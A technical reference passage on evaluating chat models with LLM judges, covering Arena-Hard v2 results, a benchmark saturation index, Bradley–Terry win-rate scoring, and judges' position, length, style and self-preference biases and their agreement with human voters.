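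According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, Arena-Hard v2 replaced the original prompts with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The original criteria had mostly filtered out creative writing requests.

Early scores on Arena-Hard v2 were much lower. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a third-party list of published results, gives September 2025 scores of 57.4 for DeepSeek R1, 54.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50 for o3-mini. The score of 50 suggests that o3-mini was the baseline, since a model compared with itself should win half the time. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from a stronger baseline rather than harder prompts. The list also shows Qwen3-32B rising from 44.0 to 55.6 after training with the method from *RLBFF*, so the new version had room to show a gain from feedback-based training.

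The top scores in 2026 are less clear, and the available figures are a reason to check for saturation rather than evidence of it. In April, Wizwand listed a best win rate of 98.11% for the original Arena-Hard. In June, it listed best scores for v2 of 85.9 overall and 90.8 for creative writing. If these results used the standard judges and baselines, top scores would be near the maximum on the original benchmark and approaching it on v2. But the summary tables omit the models, judges and baselines. The June table also lists v2 several times under slightly different names, with "best" scores of 7.03, 18.2, 73.2 and 85.9, so the numbers evidently don't come from one consistent leaderboard.

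### When a benchmark is spent

A high top score is not enough to retire a benchmark, since good models may still be far enough apart to rank. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a saturation index based on the gap between the best and fifth-best models. Let s₁ and s₅ be their scores as fractions of the maximum, and let n be the number of test questions:

standard error of the gap = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n)

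R = (s₁ − s₅)/standard error of the gap

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues describe an index of at least 0.7 as high and at least 0.9 as very high. At 0.7, the gap is about 0.6 standard errors, far below the 1.96 needed to call the two models different at 95% confidence.

The table below applies the formula to scores mentioned in this reference. For MT-Bench, it uses the five large models in the *Qwen2 Technical Report*, converts their marks to fractions of the nine-point range, and treats each of the 160 marks as a question.

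| Scores | Best | Fifth | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Qwen2 report, 2024 | 9.12 | 8.61 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard, April 2024 | 82.6% | 46.8% | below 0.001 |
| Arena-Hard, later in 2024 | 79.3% | 77.6% | 0.98 |
| Arena-Hard average ratings, with the o1 models | 0.791 | 0.714 | 0.70 |

The top models on MT-Bench scored close to the maximum, while the top models on Arena-Hard still lost about a fifth of their comparisons. Yet Arena-Hard's index rose from almost 0 to 0.98 within months, which makes it look more exhausted than MT-Bench. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only when the best models are both indistinguishable and near the highest score it seems to allow. If they are indistinguishable at a lower score, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may still score clearly higher, as the o1 models did. The index measures only the gap between the best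 models, so distinguishing saturation from stagnation also requires the top score.

The index also depends heavily on the estimate of error. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so Arena-Hard's 500 prompts count as about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their comparison. For the later Arena-Hard leaderboard, the formula gives a standard error of 12.3 percentage points for the gap between first and fifth place. The leaderboard's own confidence intervals imply about 1.6 points. Using that figure would lower the index from 0.98 (very high) to 0.34 (moderate).

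Akhtar and colleagues say that judge-based scores need their own error estimates, and this example shows why. Even the leaderboard's intervals leave out disagreement between judges. The ranking of benchmarks is more stable than their exact values. When the researchers used the top three models instead of the top five, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but only 48.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category.

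On the index, 29 of 60 text benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than the 28 with fixed answers. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to help either, but only four benchmarks did this. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula gives the same gap more weight when there are more questions.

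Benchmarks written or chosen by experts held up better than others of a similar age, but a prompt that every model fails may be faulty rather than hard. Akhtar and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. OpenAI found that many of its tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. In a judge-scored benchmark, a wrong reference solution could likewise lead the judge to reject correct answers, so developers should read the prompts that every model fails before adding more like them.

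Some benchmarks may stop separating models because people disagree about what a good answer is. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, used the same index to compare types of task. The best models had nearly perfect scores on maths benchmarks with high saturation. On most writing benchmarks, the best scores were well below the maximum, yet all but one of these benchmarks had high saturation. Majumdar suggests that writing depends on readers' tastes, which the prompt doesn't specify, so no model can satisfy everyone.

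Scores can also cluster near the maximum because the judge can't tell good writing from excellent writing. To test this, a developer could show people pairs of answers from the top models. If most readers prefer the same answers, the judge is missing a real difference and needs better instructions or replacement. If readers split evenly, harder writing prompts may not help much, because there may be no agreed difference for a judge to detect.

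## Pairwise judging and its biases

A judge that gives two answers a 10 each may still prefer one of them. In pairwise comparison, the judge only has to pick the better answer or declare a tie, so there is no top score to limit how it ranks good answers. But the result depends on the opponent, on which answer the judge reads first, and sometimes on features that have little to do with quality.

### From verdicts to scores

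Arena-Hard compares every model with one fixed baseline, an early GPT-4. For each of the 500 prompts, the judge writes its own answer before it reads the other two. It then rates answer A as significantly better than answer B, better, about equal, worse, or significantly worse. A heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one, which LMSYS found effective for separating models. The judge repeats each comparison with the answers swapped, so each model receives 1,000 judgments.

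The five verdicts also form a small bounded scale, and judges use it differently. Claude 3 Opus was especially unlikely to rate an answer significantly better, while GPT-4 Turbo did so more often.

LMSYS turns the verdicts into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank competitors from the results of their contests. Each model i has a strength θ_i, and the chance that it beats model j depends only on the difference in strength:

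P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a question. Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model 73%. Adding the same number to every strength changes nothing, so one model, usually the baseline, can have a strength of 0. A program then looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely, by maximising this sum over all ordered pairs of models:

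Σ W_ij × ln P(i beats j)

W_ij is the number of times model i beat model j. If a model wins 80 of 100 comparisons with the baseline, its estimated strength relative to the baseline is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Multiplying strengths by about 174 converts them to Elo points, the unit of the Chatbot Arena ratings.

The statistical model is most useful when chat models have been compared with different opponents. If A has been compared only with B, and B has also been compared with C, adding the two differences in strength predicts how A would do against C. When every chat model has been compared only with the baseline, the calculation adds little, because converting a chat model's strength back to a win rate returns the original win rate.

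### The ceiling on a fixed-baseline win rate

Suppose the five quality levels in the earlier worked curve, θ = 0 to 4, are Bradley–Terry strengths.

| θ | Win rate against the model one level below | Win rate against a baseline at θ = 0 | Win rate against a baseline at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 73% | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 98% | 73% |

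Each new model beats its predecessor 73% of the time, regardless of how good the two models are. But the win rate against the baseline at θ = 0 rises by less with each new model, first by 23 percentage points, then by 15, 7 and 3. These win rates follow the same flattening curve as the single-answer scores, with a ceiling of 100% instead of 10.

The baseline also affects how many comparisons a developer needs. Comparing the θ = 4 and θ = 3 models directly, a developer would need about 18 comparisons for the expected result to reach the usual 95% threshold. Comparing each model with the baseline at θ = 0 instead would take about 280 comparisons per model.

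The two versions of GPT-4 Turbo that led the April 2024 leaderboard were only 4.6 points apart, but by the Bradley–Terry formula the better one would win about 57% of direct contests. Closer to the top of the scale, score gaps understate differences between models even more. If a successor beat the model with the best listed Arena-Hard score, 98.11%, in 73% of comparisons, its score would be only 1.2 points higher.

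Replacing the baseline with a stronger model restores the gaps between the top models, as the last column of the table shows, but compresses the weaker models' scores near 0%. It also makes old and new scores incomparable unless some models are judged against both baselines.

A win rate mainly measures how consistently the judge prefers one model, so improvements that each produce a 73% win rate may not be equally valuable. A new version that improved every answer very slightly would win every comparison if the judge always noticed. Arena-Hard's five possible verdicts record the size of a difference only coarsely.

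### Agreement among judges

Anand tested whether judges agree more about pairs of answers than about single answers. Four judges compared 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini on 24 prompts. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, which produced 4,608 verdicts. After incomplete results were removed, the analysis combining both orders covered 11 systems and 19 prompts.

With pairwise judging, the reliability limit for one judge was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). Anand compares this with limits of 0.600 to 0.798 for single-answer scoring. The variance from judges disagreeing about particular systems, V(sj), was about 1% of the variance between systems, compared with about two-thirds for single-answer scores on MT-Bench prompts.

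The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of pairwise judging, because the range of 0.600 to 0.798 omits Anand's best single-answer results. With the six current judges, single-answer scoring reached 0.829 on AlpacaEval 2, 0.918 on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.929 on the prompts Anand selected. The pairwise format therefore has a large advantage on MT-Bench prompts and possibly a small one where the prompts and judges are good.

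The 11 systems also ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini, and a wide range of ability raises reliability. Without the 2023 models, the limit fell only to 0.954–0.974, although the lower end of the uncertainty range was 0.824. The experiment is too small to show how much better pairwise judging is than the best single-answer methods.

Small gains can be undetectable even when the reliability limit is high. With one judge, the minimum detectable difference was 19.1 percentage points for 30 prompts, 10.1 for 500 (Arena-Hard's usual number), and 9.8 for 805 (AlpacaEval 2's number). By Anand's formula, it would still be about 9.2 with unlimited prompts. Reliability can be high despite this because the systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%. An error of nine points is small compared with that range, but it matters a lot when comparing two similar checkpoints.

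Anand also collected 53 published improvements in win rate, with a median of 7.0 points. At the benchmarks' usual numbers of prompts, 37 were smaller than the difference detectable with one judge, and 27 were smaller than the difference detectable with two. SimPO training improved Llama 3 8B Instruct by 18.7 points on AlpacaEval and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, gains that would exceed these thresholds. The thresholds are rough guides, because they come from Anand's own prompts, judges and baseline.

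As with single-answer scores, some of the agreement may come from a bias that all four judges share.

### Which answer comes first

In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge read its answer first than when the judge read the same answer second. Anand notes that this exceeds the median published gain of 7.0 points. The full 8.6 points would distort a comparison only if one system always came first and its rival always second. If both came first against the same baseline, the average advantage would cancel out. But the advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, and these differences would not cancel out.

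Zheng and colleagues measured position bias in 2023 by generating two GPT-3.5 answers to each first-turn MT-Bench question and having LLM judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results for 65.0% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first in 30.0%, and favoured the second in 5.0%. GPT-3.5 was consistent for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. The test was hard because even people could not tell some of the paired answers apart.

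The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and declare a winner only if the same answer wins twice. This doubles the number of judge calls. Assigning the order at random avoids the extra calls and works on average over many prompts. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three example judgments to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They worried that the examples might introduce new biases.

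Position bias varies widely among current judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

A judge's average bias can be near zero even when its verdicts are unstable, because favouring the first answer on some prompts cancels out favouring the second on as many others. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. Among the 16 judges with this measurement, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 65% consistency in 2023, because the MT-Bench pairs came from different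 models and were easier to tell apart.

Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, yet its test–retest reliability was 0.992. Swapping the order exposes the bias, but if a judge always chooses the first answer, combining its two verdicts gives a tie and does not show which answer is better.

### Length and style

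Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges reward padding. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

Padding is an extreme case, and extra length often brings useful detail. LMSYS tested a more ordinary change by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo different general instructions on Arena-Hard.

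| Instruction to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Be chatty | 23.9% | 28.5% |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 29.9% | 40.8% |

Asking for detail raised the average answer length from 328 tokens to 421. Chatty answers were also longer than the originals but gained almost nothing, so the judges were not rewarding length alone. The experiment can't show how much of the gain from detail reflects better answers. But the same answers gained 6.7 points under one judge and 12.8 under the other, so for any given group of readers, at least one judge must have given detail the wrong weight.

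AlpacaEval corrects for length with a regression model that estimates what the judge would prefer if both responses were the same length. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that the correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 95.0% for 20 models. Some of the improvement may come from their use of an Arena ranking that had itself been adjusted for style.

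Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They warn that this result comes from one grading prompt and one measure of length bias. It's also a little surprising, since better answers are often longer, so even an unbiased judge would prefer the longer one more often than not.

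Pairwise comparison may make such biases worse by drawing attention to the differences between two answers. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that judges favored wordiness and an authoritative tone more strongly when comparing answers than when grading them separately.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared pairwise judging with single-answer scoring on MT-Bench answers, using four open-weight judges. For each pair, they had another model rewrite the answer the judge ranked lower to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten answer then ranked above the other in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only about 9% of comparisons based on single-answer scores.

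Some of the 35% may be legitimate, because a rewrite can make an answer clearer without adding facts. Tripathi and colleagues avoided this objection in a second experiment by using prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only those rules. When they made a rule-breaking answer more assertive, pairwise judges became much less accurate at picking the answer that obeyed the rules. Single-answer scores stayed about as accurate.

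In the same experiment, when both answers obeyed every rule, single-answer judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. Pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. The single-answer ties were correct here, but the scale probably helped, since two flawless answers both belong at the top of it. A ceiling can therefore keep irrelevant differences from affecting scores, although it also hides real improvements.

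The risk is greatest when RLHF has rewarded such features, because successive checkpoints may then differ in the same features that mislead a pairwise judge. However, Tripathi and colleagues did not test GPT or Claude models as judges, and stronger judges may be misled less often by these features.

Other work favours pairwise judging on ordinary answers. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes pairwise verdicts as generally more stable and closer to human judgement than absolute scores. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) reports that existing calibration methods could not align single-answer scores with human judgement, even with labelled data. Both findings can hold if comparing answers helps a judge notice both real and superficial differences.

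Jeong and colleagues propose a compromise called PREPAIR, in which the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them. It outperformed ordinary pairwise judging on a set of deliberately misleading answers, and single-answer grading on MT-Bench.

### Self-preference and the choice of judge

A judge may favour answers from its own model family, but this bias is hard to isolate. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. Both also favoured some rival models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that they had too little data to say whether self-preference existed.

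It is similarly unclear whether Claude 3 Opus favours Claude models when judging Arena-Hard. When it replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the three Claude 3 models gained between 11.4 and 16.8 percentage points, but Yi-34B-Chat gained 23.5 and Starling-7B gained about 22. Claude 3 Opus also still ranked a version of GPT-4 Turbo above itself.

Some of these gains may occur because the judge gives fewer strong verdicts. If it calls fewer losses significant, models that lose to the baseline move closer to 50%. This can't explain why Claude 3 Opus itself rose from 60.4% to 71.8%, so some self-preference is possible. In Anand's single-answer data, self-preference accounted for only 0.8% to 4.8% of the disagreement between judges about particular systems.

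Score changes this large seem to conflict with Anand's finding that pairwise judges barely disagree. Across the nine models that LMSYS scored with both judges, the changes imply a V(sj) between four and five times Anand's estimate. This suggests that one good judge is not always enough, though the figure may not apply to current judges because LMSYS used two judges from 2024 and technical prompts.

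Using a judge from a different family than the models it compares removes the most obvious source of bias, which is a judge's preference for its own family. This matters less when comparing two checkpoints of one model, because that preference should mostly cancel out.

### Verdicts that form a cycle

A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These verdicts are non-transitive, so no ranking of the three answers fits them all. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem, because numbers always have an order. Wang and colleagues also count contradictions that involve ties, for example when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C.

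A judge's pairwise preferences can form a cycle even when each of its criteria ranks the answers consistently. Suppose accuracy ranks three answers A, B, C, brevity ranks them B, C, A, and tone ranks them C, A, B. A judge that prefers the answer ahead on two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that this kind of mixture explains apparent inconsistency in language models.

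Xu and colleagues measured cycles among groups of three models on AlpacaEval. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured them for long answers to questions, and Tripathi and colleagues used answers from a public preference dataset.

| Source | Judge | Share of cases with non-transitive verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |
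| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |

A judge that picked winners at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are cyclic. GPT-3.5 Turbo was therefore close to guessing. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, cycles were most common when all three models were about equally good. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that voting research has long found the same pattern among nearly equal alternatives. Successive checkpoints of one model are also often nearly equal in quality.

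Cycles on individual prompts mostly disappear when results are averaged across prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another and found no cycle among the overall win rates, but the size of a lead still depended on the opponent. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of those with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore predict a 68% win rate for GPT-4 Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%.

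Such small discrepancies were enough to change the rankings. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every list. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two lists. When many scores are close, though, a model can change rank even if its measured strength barely changes.

One remedy is a round robin, in which the judge compares every pair of models and the Bradley–Terry model combines the results. This raised the length-corrected correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, a much smaller improvement than the length correction made. The fitted strengths also don't show any cycles that remain. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a 60% win rate, Bradley–Terry gives all three the same strength.

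Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints can mislead. The second checkpoint may beat the first and the third may beat the second, yet the third may not beat the first. A developer can check for this by also comparing the latest checkpoint with a much earlier one.

### Agreement with people

Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges' pairwise verdicts with human votes on MT-Bench answers. This measures the judges, not the chat models that wrote the answers. Agreement ranged from 78.8% to 85.1% when they left out pairs that people had called a tie. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

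kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The table shows some of the judges.

| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench, ties excluded | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 |
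| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 0.372 |

Chance agreement cannot account for the whole gap between the first two columns, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one-third, since a verdict can be A, B or a tie. Agreement of 84.9% would then give a kappa of 0.77, not 0.511. The kappa values apparently include the pairs that people called ties, which are harder for judges. A kappa of 0.511 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all pairs.

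By the same conversion, the 63% agreement between two people in the 2023 study would give a kappa of about 0.44. The 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511, so the best judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. A low kappa on MT-Bench partly reflects disagreement among the voters.

MT-Bench votes are a poor way to choose between judges. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench, where the labels are objective, GPT-4o had 0.309 and GPT-5.4 had 0.606. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but one of the lowest on JudgeBench. A judge that matches people's preferences when answers are easy to judge may therefore be unable to find the mistake that separates two strong answers.

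### When to grade answers one at a time

Single-answer grading can show whether answers are good enough to use. Given two bad answers, a pairwise judge must prefer one or declare a tie, so a model can win most of its comparisons and still be unfit for the task. Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scores for instruction following and correctness, where a judge can check each answer against a fixed requirement.

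Single-answer grading also takes less computation than pairwise judging on the same prompts. Comparing a model with one baseline in both orders takes two calls per prompt, each with two answers, so the judge reads about four times as much answer text. For the 28 models on the 2023 leaderboard, single-answer grading takes 28 calls per prompt, while pairwise judging in both orders would take 54 with a fixed baseline and 756 with a full round robin. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons in a round robin by matching each new model with opponents of similar strength. Adding a model to a list of 20 then takes about five opponents instead of about 20, and the rankings are nearly identical.

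In 2024, LMSYS put the cost of testing one model at $10 for MT-Bench and $25 for Arena-Hard. These totals don't isolate the effect of the judging format on cost, because Arena-Hard used more than six times as many judgments, at a lower cost per judgment. Single-answer grading can also lose its price advantage if it needs more judges. On MT-Bench prompts with a general rubric, Anand needed five current judges to reach a reliability of 0.8, while one judge was enough in the pairwise experiment.
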